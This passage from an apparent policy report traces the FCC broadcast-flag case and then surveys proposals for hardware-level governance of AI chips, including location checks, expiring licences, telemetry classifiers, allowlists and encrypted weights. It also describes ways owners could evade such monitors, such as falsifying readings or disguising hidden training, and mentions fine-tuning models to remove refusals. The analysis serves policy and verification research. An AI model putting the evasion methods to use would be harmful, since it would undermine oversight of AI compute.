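Nine organisations representing libraries and consumers challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington. Gilmore's message lists EFF among those who sued, so one of GNU Radio's chief defenders was also part of the case. The challengers argued that the FCC lacked authority, that the rule conflicted with copyright law, and that the agency had not reasoned properly. Judge Edwards (2005) wrote the opinion in *American Library Association v. FCC* for a three-judge panel, which accepted the first argument and did not consider the others.

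The court first had to decide whether the challengers could sue at all, since US federal courts hear only parties who face a real injury. The MPAA argued that they faced none. The court found that they did, based on a statement from a librarian at North Carolina State University. Her library helped a professor put short clips from a programme on Univision, a Spanish-language network, on a password-protected site for students learning Spanish at a distance. The rule would probably have stopped this. That one lawful use, which did not involve software radio, was enough for the case to go ahead.

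A US agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. The FCC could not cite any law that specifically allowed it to require receivers to obey a flag, so it relied on ancillary jurisdiction. This lets the FCC regulate something that no specific provision mentions if the subject falls within the agency's general authority over communication by wire or radio, and if the regulation is reasonably connected to a duty that Congress has assigned to it.

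The court held that the rule failed the first condition. The flag limited only what a set could do with a programme after receiving it, and was not needed to transmit the programme and did not affect whether a set could receive it. The FCC had argued that the Communications Act of 1934 defines radio communication to include the "apparatus" used to receive it, and that a television is such an apparatus. But the definition covers only apparatus "incidental to" a transmission. The court read this as giving the FCC, at most, general authority over a receiver while it was taking part in a communication, and not over everything it might do later.

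The court was distinguishing between receiving a programme and using it, and that distinction holds even when the two happen almost together. The word "after" is arguably imprecise, because a receiver looks for the flag while the programme is still on the air, perhaps a fraction of a second behind the signal.

The court cited a 1972 case about the Sears Tower in Chicago to show where the FCC's argument might lead. Residents had complained that the skyscraper would cause ghost images on their televisions and wanted the FCC to intervene. Another appeals court agreed with the FCC that the agency had no power over the construction. If the FCC could regulate anything that affected communications, its authority would have almost no limit.

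Later laws also suggested that the FCC lacked general control over the design of receivers. In 1962 Congress allowed the FCC to require that televisions receive all the channels it had allocated, after removing a broader power over receiver performance from the bill. In 1982 Congress let the agency set standards for how well home electronics resist radio interference. Neither law would have been necessary if the agency already had general control. The FCC admitted that it had never before used its ancillary jurisdiction over manufacturers in this way. Kathleen Abernathy, a commissioner who voted for the rule, said in 2003 that she had been unsure about the agency's authority and hoped a court would review the matter before the rule took effect.

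The court cancelled the requirement that new receivers recognise the flag, so it did not take effect on 1 July 2005 as planned. The opinion does not mention GNU Radio or open source software. The court noted that critics had called the flag an inadequate way to protect programmes, but it did not assess whether they were right, and the FCC would have lost even if the flag had been impossible to defeat.

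The court's reasoning would not even have protected GNU Radio from every kind of regulation. Demodulation is part of receiving a signal, and the court thought the FCC's authority over receivers was strongest during reception. Congress could also have given the FCC the power it lacked. According to the Congressional Research Service, two bills in 2006 contained a proposal by Senator Ted Stevens to give the FCC express authority to bring the flag back. Neither became law. The FCC removed the text of the cancelled rule from the federal rulebook in August 2011.

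### What the demonstration proved

GNU Radio proved that a PC with a tuner and a fast analog-to-digital converter could receive digital television without a special chip. Anyone could copy the program that turned this equipment into a television receiver. This was a problem for the broadcast flag rule, which was aimed at companies that made and sold demodulators. The FCC could inspect televisions and tuner cards, but to cover every software receiver it would have had to regulate either general-purpose converters and PCs or the publication of code.

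How much this delay mattered depends on what the flag was supposed to achieve. Waiting 40 times the length of a show made GNU Radio impractical for watching the news, but someone who wanted to put a two-hour film on the internet would have waited only a little over three days. If one perfect copy was enough to defeat the flag, as Blossom's slides implied, GNU Radio was already fast enough in 2003. But the FCC aimed to discourage most viewers, and it adopted the rule knowing that skilled people could build software demodulators. GNU Radio did not threaten that aim, because few viewers would have bought a converter card and compiled a demodulator.

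There were also easier ways to get an unprotected copy. EFF told the FCC that analogue outputs, older receivers and the allowance for lower-resolution computer displays were each "a far more serious vulnerability" than software demodulators. EFF wanted the FCC to leave GNU Radio alone, so it had a reason to play down the threat, but it was probably right, because an old tuner card gave the same recording without the 40-hour wait.

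Nobody learned how the rule would have worked in practice. The FCC never ordered a website to remove GNU Radio, and no developer had to choose between obeying the rule and publishing the code. There is some evidence that large companies would have complied. In 2008, with no rule in force, Microsoft confirmed that its Windows Media Center software obeyed the flag, after viewers found that they could not record certain NBC programmes. Free software might have become more important if the rule had been in force. Its developers had little reason to work on a faster receiver while a $190 card was good enough, but a ban on new cards would have given them a reason to do so.

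## What has been proposed for AI chips?

The proposal closest to becoming law is the US Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check whether data-centre AI chips sold abroad have been diverted to countries such as China. The act concerns where a chip is, not what it computes. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Researchers have proposed mechanisms that would do more, including chips that stop working without a renewed licence. No country appears to have a law or bill that requires a chip to check which model it is running.

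### What the Chip Security Act would require

The most detailed version from 2026 is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), an amendment to the defence bill from a Michigan member of the House of Representatives. It covers AI chips and computers in certain US export-control categories, but only if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. It excludes central processors, network switches and graphics cards sold for home computers.

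The requirement would apply when somebody exports a product, re-exports it, or transfers it within a foreign country. It would not apply to chips in the United States. The broadcast flag rule, by contrast, covered receivers sold to Americans and exempted those made solely for export.

Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for each covered product, one that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Despite its name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. Commerce could accept any of the following:

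- periodic visits by auditors who count the chips at the approved site;
- periodic attestations by a trusted company that it can account for all its chips;
- location checks that time a signal between the chip and a trusted server;
- any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

An "attestation" here is a company's own statement, not the remote attestation that a chip signs. Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and buyers, so a data centre in one country might need only an annual visit while another might have to run location software.

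The visits may be the weakest option. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the word "periodic" does not require inspections to be random or at short notice, so a data centre's owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Rehman has no legal training and does not present the post as deep research, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors use surprise visits for the same reason.

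Under its rules of construction, the amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely; geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area; or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Read literally, these rules limit what the act orders Commerce to do but don't prohibit the department from requiring such features under its other powers.

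### Who would have to report tampering?

An earlier discussion draft by Huizenga (2025), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, was stricter about tampering. It would have required anyone licensed to export the chips to tell Commerce promptly on learning, from credible information, that a chip was in the wrong place or had gone to the wrong user, or that somebody had tampered or tried to tamper with its security mechanism.

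The June 2026 amendment made this duty optional. Commerce's final rule "may include" a requirement to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be, including when there is evidence of tampering. The rule would have to allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before reporting. The amendment does not specify who would report, and leaves Commerce to consult the public on that.

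Other parts of the text became weaker too. The 2025 draft required a mechanism "that permits location verification", whereas the 2026 versions require only a way to tell whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, called for this "to the maximum extent practicable". By June the requirement applied only to the extent that it matched recommendations in a report that Commerce would write. The 2025 draft would also have obliged Commerce to require any improved mechanisms it identified, but the 2026 amendment only allows it to.

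None of these versions has an equivalent of the FCC's ordinary-user standard. The amendment leaves most of the robustness question to a later study, in which Commerce would examine ways to prevent tampering and how easily people could defeat them. As part of that study, Commerce would also have to estimate the cost of tampering with chips "at-scale". This improves on anything in the broadcast flag rule, because the estimate would have to account for experts who share their work.

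If the president signed the act at the end of December 2026, owners might not face a serious robustness requirement until late 2030. Commerce would owe Congress an initial report by late July 2027, draft regulations by late September and a final rule by the end of that year. The tampering study would be due by the end of 2028, and Commerce would then have up to two more years to require better mechanisms.

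### From committee to the defence bill

Lawmakers introduced the act in May 2025, saying the technology to implement it already existed. After the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026, supporters tried to attach the act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

Huizenga filed his amendment on 28 June. In mid-July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The House approved its version of the NDAA on 22 July, according to *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (Ripon Advance, 2026). In the Senate, only the Armed Services Committee had passed a version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House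 and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two texts.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Negotiators were expected to release the combined text within days.

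So the act was likely to pass but was not yet law on 4 December, and its final wording could still differ from Huizenga's. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. That report appeared on the same day as Scott's endorsement and may not reflect it.

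Like the act, the two measures accompanying it do not cover models. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as capable as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make chips. Because Congress itself would give Commerce its powers over chips, the objection that ended the broadcast flag rule would not apply.

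### How to locate a chip by timing a signal

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends a chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. The signature shows which chip replied, and the round-trip time sets a maximum on the chip's distance from the server.

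Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. If the round trip took *t* milliseconds, the signal spent at most half of that going each way, so:

distance ≤ 200 km × *t* ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km away, because a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre. A cautious verifier might allow for radio links, in which signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond. This would raise the limit to 1,500 km, which still excludes Hong Kong.

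An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away than it is, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner. Passing the server's message through a computer near the landmark does not help, because that computer must still wait for the distant chip's signature. The check does depend on how well the chip's key is protected, because an owner who extracted it could sign replies from anywhere.

A slow reply proves very little, because the chip might be in Shanghai or in the right building behind a congested network. Cables also take indirect routes and routers add delays, so most estimates are looser than the physical limit. With several servers, a verifier can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

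Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That distance adds about a third of a millisecond to the round trip, so even a short router delay would use up the margin. The method can distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not reliably one data centre from its neighbour. It also cannot show who is using a chip, so a chip in Malaysia would pass every check even if a company in China were renting it over the internet.

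NVIDIA already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says it combines data from the server with communication delays to assess whether a chip is in an authorised place. NVIDIA introduced the tool in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would expand its export compliance programmes and require non-US "neoclouds", companies whose business is renting out GPUs, to use the tool. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA did not say when the requirement would start, which chip models it would cover or what would happen to companies that refused.

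*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence is also available as open source software. Unlike a flag check in GNU Radio, the tool relies on a key inside the chip. An owner can rewrite the part of the program that runs on the server but can't produce the chip's signature without the chip. An owner can also delete the program, and the chip will keep working. Any consequence then depends on NVIDIA or the US government noticing that the reports have stopped and refusing to sell that owner more chips.

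### Chips that limit their own use

Several research proposals would have the chip itself restrict what its owner can do. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, set out two of them in their 2024 working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*.

The first proposal is a licence that runs out. A chip would be licensed to do a limited amount of processing and would count how much it had done. When it reached the limit, the owner would need a new licence signed by the issuer. The chip would check the signature, much as it already does for its firmware, and then reset its count. Kulp and colleagues call this "offline licensing" because the owner could load the licence without connecting the chip to the internet. If each licence covered a month of normal work, a smuggled chip would run for at most about a month.

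The chip records only how much work it has done, not whether it was running a weather simulation or an altered language model. The issuer could ask the owner what the chip was used for before renewing the licence, but would have to rely on the answer or on an inspection. The likely opponent is a buyer who has physical possession of the chip and perhaps a government's help, so the counter and the public key used to check licences would have to withstand a determined attack. Current chips have some of the necessary parts, but Kulp and colleagues proposed a design and had no finished product to test.

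They also propose limiting how chips connect to one another. Companies train the largest models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data over very fast links. Under what the paper calls a "fixed set", a chip could use fast links only with a predetermined group of other chips. If each group had 64 chips, a buyer with 6,400 chips would have a hundred separate groups and could not easily combine them into one large training machine. The mechanism, which is also only a design, would measure which chips are connected and how fast data moves between them. It is meant to stop an owner from building a large cluster out of chips that were sold for smaller jobs.

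A limit of this kind would do little to restrict inference with open weights, because running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with 600 billion weights stored at one byte each takes up 600 gigabytes. Eight NVIDIA H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, have 1,128 gigabytes in total. Any group of chips large enough for ordinary commercial work could therefore run that model, and an owner could serve more people by running more copies in separate groups.

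### Metering and monitoring

The simplest meter counts operations, as the licensed chip does. Yonadav Shavit proposed a more informative one in the 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which is about how a government could verify that nobody has broken a rule on large training runs.

In Shavit's scheme, a chip's firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, in a form that inspectors can check later. The developer keeps records of each training run. When inspectors examine a sample of chips, the developer has to show that the snapshots came from the runs it declared. A snapshot that matches no declared run is evidence of a hidden run. Inspectors would also need a list of the relevant chips and their owners, because the scheme cannot detect training on chips missing from that list.

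Shavit assumes that the developer may be trying to cheat and may be a government. The proposal is a framework that leaves some research problems unsolved, including how to check training records efficiently without exposing the developer's secrets. It comes closer to identifying a model than licences or location checks do, because it involves inspecting actual weights. But it applies only to training, and only after the fact. Somebody who downloads finished weights and just runs them has no training run to declare, and the rules Shavit had in mind would not forbid running them.

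Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most ambitious of these ideas. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple described them in the 2025 paper *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Each AI chip would be paired with a guarantee processor that monitors how the chip is used and can enforce rules. A secure enclosure would protect both from physical tampering. The design would be open source so that rival governments could check that it contained no hidden functions, and its rules could be updated as agreements changed.

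The rules loaded into a flexHEG would therefore determine what it measures. The proposed uses include caps on the computing power used for training, evaluations of a model that do not reveal its weights, and controls on where a model may be deployed. The assumed opponent is about as strong as one can be, because two governments that had signed an agreement would each hold their own chips in their own buildings. FlexHEG is also the least mature of the proposals, since it needs new hardware, a tamper-resistant enclosure and rules precise enough for a processor to enforce.

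### Which of these depend on the model?

The table compares the proposals. The last column matters most for open-weight models, because a mechanism that does not take the model into account cannot treat a dangerous model differently from a harmless one.

| Mechanism | What it measures | Assumed opponent | Maturity in late 2026 | Does it depend on which model is running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | Whether the chips are at the approved site | Smuggler or dishonest data centre | In use; NVIDIA already visits customers' sites | No |
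| Location by signal delay | Greatest possible distance from a server | Smuggler | In use through Fleet Intelligence | No |
| Expiring licence | Processing done since the last renewal | Owner, perhaps with state help | Design | No, though an issuer could ask before renewing |
| Cluster limit | Which chips are linked, and how fast | Owner building a large training cluster | Design | No |
| Training monitor | Snapshots of weights, compared with training records | Developer or state hiding a training run | Framework with open problems | Partly, but only afterwards |
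| FlexHEG | Whatever its current rules specify | State that holds the chips | Early design | It could, if somebody wrote a workable rule |

The mechanisms that are ready to use all have "no" in the last column. This is partly because governments want them for export control, and the US can try to keep chips out of China without knowing what a chip in Frankfurt is running. The European Union's AI Act regulates models, but it places duties on the companies that develop and deploy them, not on chips. Whether a chip could recognise a model at all is a separate technical question.

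### Is it feasible, and is it safe?

The chip industry has opposed the act on both grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the act, recalls NVIDIA's representatives telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. The representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

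Foster's account is one side of a private conversation, but NVIDIA's own product is better evidence for the same conclusion. NVIDIA can hardly maintain that location checks are infeasible when its own location tool covers 100,000 GPUs. It has not shown that the checks work against an owner who wants to evade them, because the customers who have installed the tool so far did so voluntarily. Voltgrid News also relays a report that the tool's attestation works only on NVIDIA's two most recent generations of chips and that well-resourced adversaries could fake a chip's location.

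NVIDIA's security objection was to remote disabling, a stronger measure than location checks. US legislators had proposed tracking devices that could disable a chip remotely if an adversary used it illegally, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. NVIDIA replied in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers would find and use them. It added that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", in a statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

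Supporters can answer that the act does not call for a kill switch, and that a location check need not be secret or able to stop anything. This is a good defense of the act itself. A chip that signs a number for a server gives an attacker little to exploit, although spies would want the government's record of where every exported chip is and who uses it. Huizenga's amendment would require Commerce to study whether stronger mechanisms might introduce new vulnerabilities.

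NVIDIA's argument has much more force against expiring licences. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could supply every smuggler with valid licences. A cyberattack or political decision that stopped the issuer from working could also halt data centres around the world as their allowances ran out. Longer allowances would reduce that danger but would give smuggled chips more time to run. FlexHEGs face a similar problem if somebody gains control of the process for updating their rules. A regulator of open-weight models would need a mechanism that can block computation, and the security objections are strongest against mechanisms of that kind.

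### Would foreign customers still buy the chips?

The other main objection is that foreign buyers will not trust chips that report to the US government. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, which the company had designed for the Chinese market, and Chinese officials have since warned it against tracking features. A year later, when Congress moved to add the three measures to the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow reported.

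China's complaints are weak evidence about the act's effect on sales, because the act is meant to keep advanced chips out of China. The reactions of buyers in friendly countries are better evidence. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells NVIDIA systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the separate export rules issued in November 2026 were already adding another layer of compliance for honest, vetted customers. He worried about "vilifying an entire region", but he was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it would help his customers get approval for GPUs.

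In his 2025 draft, Huizenga argued that better detection of smuggling could allow looser export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. The 2026 amendment calls for Commerce to recommend such changes but does not guarantee them, so foreign buyers would have to accept the checks before knowing whether they would benefit. The amendment also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden US competitiveness and other export powers have failed to deal with competing foreign chips that are free of them.

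NVIDIA now seems to think it is better off complying than resisting. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company's November announcement was a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced the first of several congressional sessions about NVIDIA chips reaching China. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who supports all three measures, said any chip leaving the country should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

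## Can a chip control which AI model it runs?

EFF noted in 2004 that open source software could resist tampering by its owner if it needed a secret, such as an encryption key, because a rewritten version would be useless without the key. Software needed no secret to receive unencrypted television, so a rewritten version could still receive it.

Using weights published without encryption doesn't require a secret key either. The file is a long list of numbers, and the developer normally also publishes the model's architecture, which specifies how to combine them. Any program that follows the architecture will produce the model's output. A government could order manufacturers to put a secret key in every AI chip, as NVIDIA already does, but there would be nothing for the key to decrypt.

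A regulator could try to get around this by having the chip classify the work it receives and block or limit some of it, but this is difficult because the chip has very little information about that work. Alternatively, developers could encrypt their weights before releasing them, so that there is a secret to protect.

### What a chip can tell about its work

A GPU receives a stream of small programs, each applying a simple operation to blocks of numbers. A language model's work is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which many scientific simulations also do. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists what a monitor beside the chip could observe without the developer's help: clock cycles, power, patterns of memory use, the number of chips involved and the basic pattern of traffic between them. The list does not include the model's name,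 its purpose or whether it refuses dangerous requests.

If somebody downloads a chat model and fine-tunes it until it stops refusing harmful requests, the altered model still has the same number of weights in the same arrangement. A chip running it performs the same operations on slightly different numbers. To tell the two versions apart, the chip would have to examine the weights, and somebody would have to know in advance which weights belonged to the dangerous version.

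A user's purpose is even harder for a chip to detect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a model that searches a computer system for security flaws. The computation is the same whether the user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them, so the chip cannot distinguish the two uses.

In one of Petrie and Aarne's designs, a developer would declare to the chip every operation in a workload, and a separate processor would recompute a random sample to check the declaration. They estimate that each chip would generate about 10 kilobytes of records a second, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would generate a gigabyte a second. The records would describe the arithmetic in detail, but a person would still have to decide what the arithmetic was for.

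### Telling training from inference

Researchers have had more success with the coarser question of whether a chip is training a model or only running one. Training includes an extra pass through the model to work out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as producing the output. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it.

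Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They used nine readings that NVIDIA's GPUs already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips doing only permitted work would get about 300 false flags at each check. Petrie and Aarne point out that a flagged developer may not want to reveal confidential work to clear itself.

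Rahman and Tajdari also tried to hide training from their own classifier, using 20 families of disguise. The classifier caught most of them, even when the disguise was new to it. The exceptions were mainly disguises designed with knowledge of how an earlier version worked, and the classifier detected these 43% to 87% of the time.

All these results assume that the readings are true. A machine's owner controls the software that reports the readings and could falsify them, so Rahman and Tajdari say that a real scheme would need hardware to protect and sign the readings and to verify the monitoring program. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that current GPUs offer little telemetry that outsiders can trust.

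In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took measurements without relying on the owner's software, by clamping a current probe around the power supply cables of one NVIDIA H200. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 other workloads. The measurement does not require the owner's cooperation, but someone has to enter the building and fit the probe, and an inspector would probably have to stay on site.

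The same test suggests why this approach would not identify a particular model. Gargiulo and Kulp scored each model using a classifier trained without data from that model. The classifier succeeded because it had learned what different models have in common when they train and when they run. To block one model, a regulator would need to measure how it differs from others.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) came closer to checking a specific workload. The monitor learned the electrical pattern of the operator's declared work, without needing examples of forbidden work, and flagged any departure from that pattern. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one GPU, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. Running continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median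 delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

These are excellent results for detecting hidden training, but every AI workload in the experiment used the same small design, with 168 million weights. Kimpson did not test whether the monitor could detect an operator swapping one model for another of the same design. It probably would not detect a fine-tuned copy, because the copy does the same arithmetic. The method also requires the operator to run only the declared work while the verifier records it. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

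Finer identification is possible. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE that distinguished families of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy, but the detailed counters it used made the work take 13 to 54 times as long. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that other researchers have recovered model architectures from a GPU's magnetic emissions. Knowing the architecture narrows the possibilities, but a developer's original model and its fine-tuned versions usually have the same one.

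### Checking which model a provider runs

Other researchers study whether companies that rent out access to a model are running the one they advertise. A company could save money by substituting a smaller or more heavily compressed model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with Meta's published weights.

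Some checks need the provider's help. Under *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider saves a compact fingerprint of the values inside the model as it produces an answer. Somebody with the same weights can then repeat the calculation and check the result against the fingerprint. Other methods produce a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically, without revealing the weights, that the provider did the calculation correctly. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system can produce these proofs for models with up to 13 billion weights, but each proof takes up to 15 minutes.

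Customers can run other checks without help, for example by sending the service many prompts and testing whether its answers could plausibly have come from the published weights. In *From Models to Services*, a test of this kind typically detected a distortion 77.4% of the time, using about ten answers to each prompt. *DiFR* (2025) describes a more sensitive method for open models, in which the customer turns off the randomness in the service's answers and repeats the same requests on a trusted copy of the model. Small numerical differences between machines remain, but 300 tokens (words or parts of words) were enough to detect heavy compression of the model almost perfectly.

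*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes methods that need the provider's cooperation from audits that use only the returned text. Neither works on someone who runs a downloaded model privately, because that person has no customers and returns no text to anyone. The tests also need a reference copy of the model the provider should be running, and a regulator looking for a secretly altered model would not have a copy of it.

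### A list of forbidden models

The simplest rule would bar a chip from running any model on a list. Its firmware could hash the weights before running them and compare the result with the hashes on the list. But a hash changes if even one weight changes. People constantly alter weights for innocent reasons, such as compressing a model to fit a smaller machine or fine-tuning it for a particular job, so a list of exact hashes would always be out of date. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had more than two million public models by 2025, according to a count cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

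The firmware could look for approximate matches instead. That would catch many fine-tuned copies of a forbidden model, including harmless ones. A copy fine-tuned to summarise contracts may be as close to the original as one fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The regulator would have to either block every version or let some dangerous ones through.

Users would have to trust both whoever maintained the list and the firmware, which would examine data in every machine's memory. A hospital or a defence contractor might object to that even if the firmware never sent anything out. For other computing, the main drawbacks would be the time spent scanning and an occasional false match.

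Once weights are public, such a list would stop only people who ran a listed model unchanged or nearly unchanged. It might still meet something like the FCC's ordinary-user standard, since most people cannot fine-tune a model. However, they could download a version that someone else had altered.

### A list of approved models

A chip could instead block every model except those that someone has approved and signed. *AttestLLM* (2025) is a research version of this idea for phones and similar devices. The manufacturer hides a watermark, a pattern that matches the particular device, in the weights of its own model. A protected part of the device checks for the pattern and lets the model run only if the pattern is complete. A supervising program then makes sure that the model running outside the protected area is the one that passed. This is meant to stop resellers and others in the supply chain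 from substituting a different model.

This is manageable when one company supplies both the device and the model, but a general-purpose AI chip runs any program its owner writes. If it accepted unsigned programs, one of them could perform the multiplications of an unsigned model. The chip would therefore have to restrict programs as well as weights. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to do this, in which developers can reach the hardware only through a framework whose limited set of functions makes some kinds of forbidden programs impossible to write.

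The public would have to trust the body that issued signatures and the software that enforced them. Requiring signatures would severely disrupt ordinary computing. A student who wrote a new simulation would need either approval or a framework that supported it. Training would need special treatment, because the weights change at every step and each change would invalidate the previous signature. Petrie and Aarne accept that developers would have to change how they work. The burden would be lightest in data centres that only serve a few standard models.

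On chips that had it, this design would still work after a model's weights became public. The chip would reject anything without a signature, so it would not need to identify dangerous models. This is the only one of the four designs that could reliably keep a particular public model off a chip, but it would do so by preventing the owner from running any unapproved software.

### Limits on the amount of computing

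A usage limit, such as the expiring licence that RAND's researchers proposed, avoids the need to identify anything.

The counter in each chip could be small. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a design by Petrie that would scatter 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each with its own allowance and its own check for a valid licence. At about 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 400 million transistors, half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari still classes chip meters and off-switches as needing further research, and cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to spread widely.

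Counting operations across many chips is more complicated because the same work can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A might add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. In Petrie and Aarne's design, every chip keeps a separate entry for each chip that contributed and attaches this log to the data it sends. The log that returns to chip A already includes A's 2,000 operations, so they aren't added again and the total stays at 3,000.

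Such a limit could restrict large training runs, but inference needs too little computing for it to be selective. A model needs roughly two operations per weight to produce one token. If it used 600 billion weights each time, an answer of 10,000 tokens would take:

2 × 600 billion × 10,000 = 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations

Petrie and Aarne give the H100's top speed as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, so the answer equals about six seconds of one chip's maximum output. A limit of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for reporting training runs under a since-revoked US order, would allow more than eight billion such answers. A limit low enough to prevent one dangerous answer would make the chip useless for almost everything else.

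Owners would have to trust the licensing authority not to cut them off, and the authority would have to trust the meter. Every user would need a licence, including weather forecasters who had never run a language model. The limit wouldn't depend on a model's weights, so it could still help after they were published against misuse that needs a lot of computing, such as running thousands of copies of a model at once. Gomes suggests capping only work that the owner has not attested, which would put pressure on heavy users to disclose what they were running and leave small users alone.

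### Encrypted weights

The remaining design restores the secret that television lacked. The developer releases only encrypted weights, and only certain chips can unlock them.

*Tessera* (2026), a reference design for AI chips in personal devices, shows how this could work. Like NVIDIA's H100, each chip has a private key that its owner cannot read. Only a secure enclave (a processor isolated from the rest of the machine) can use this key, and the matching public key appears in the chip's certificate. The developer encrypts a model's weights with a random key made for that model, then uses the chip's public key to encrypt the model's key and a hash of the application allowed to use the model. When the owner starts the application, the enclave decrypts the model's key, checks the application against the hash and passes the key to a circuit that decrypts the weights on their way from memory to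 the AI processor.

The owner can copy the encrypted file, but another chip cannot decrypt it. The application could even be open source, as EFF's exception allowed. The owner could rewrite it, but the new version would have a different hash, so the enclave would not release the key.

In *LLA* (2025), the developer instead alters the model so that it works properly only if the chip rearranges certain values during the calculation, in an order that depends on a secret key. Anyone can download the model, but with the wrong key its answers are very poor.

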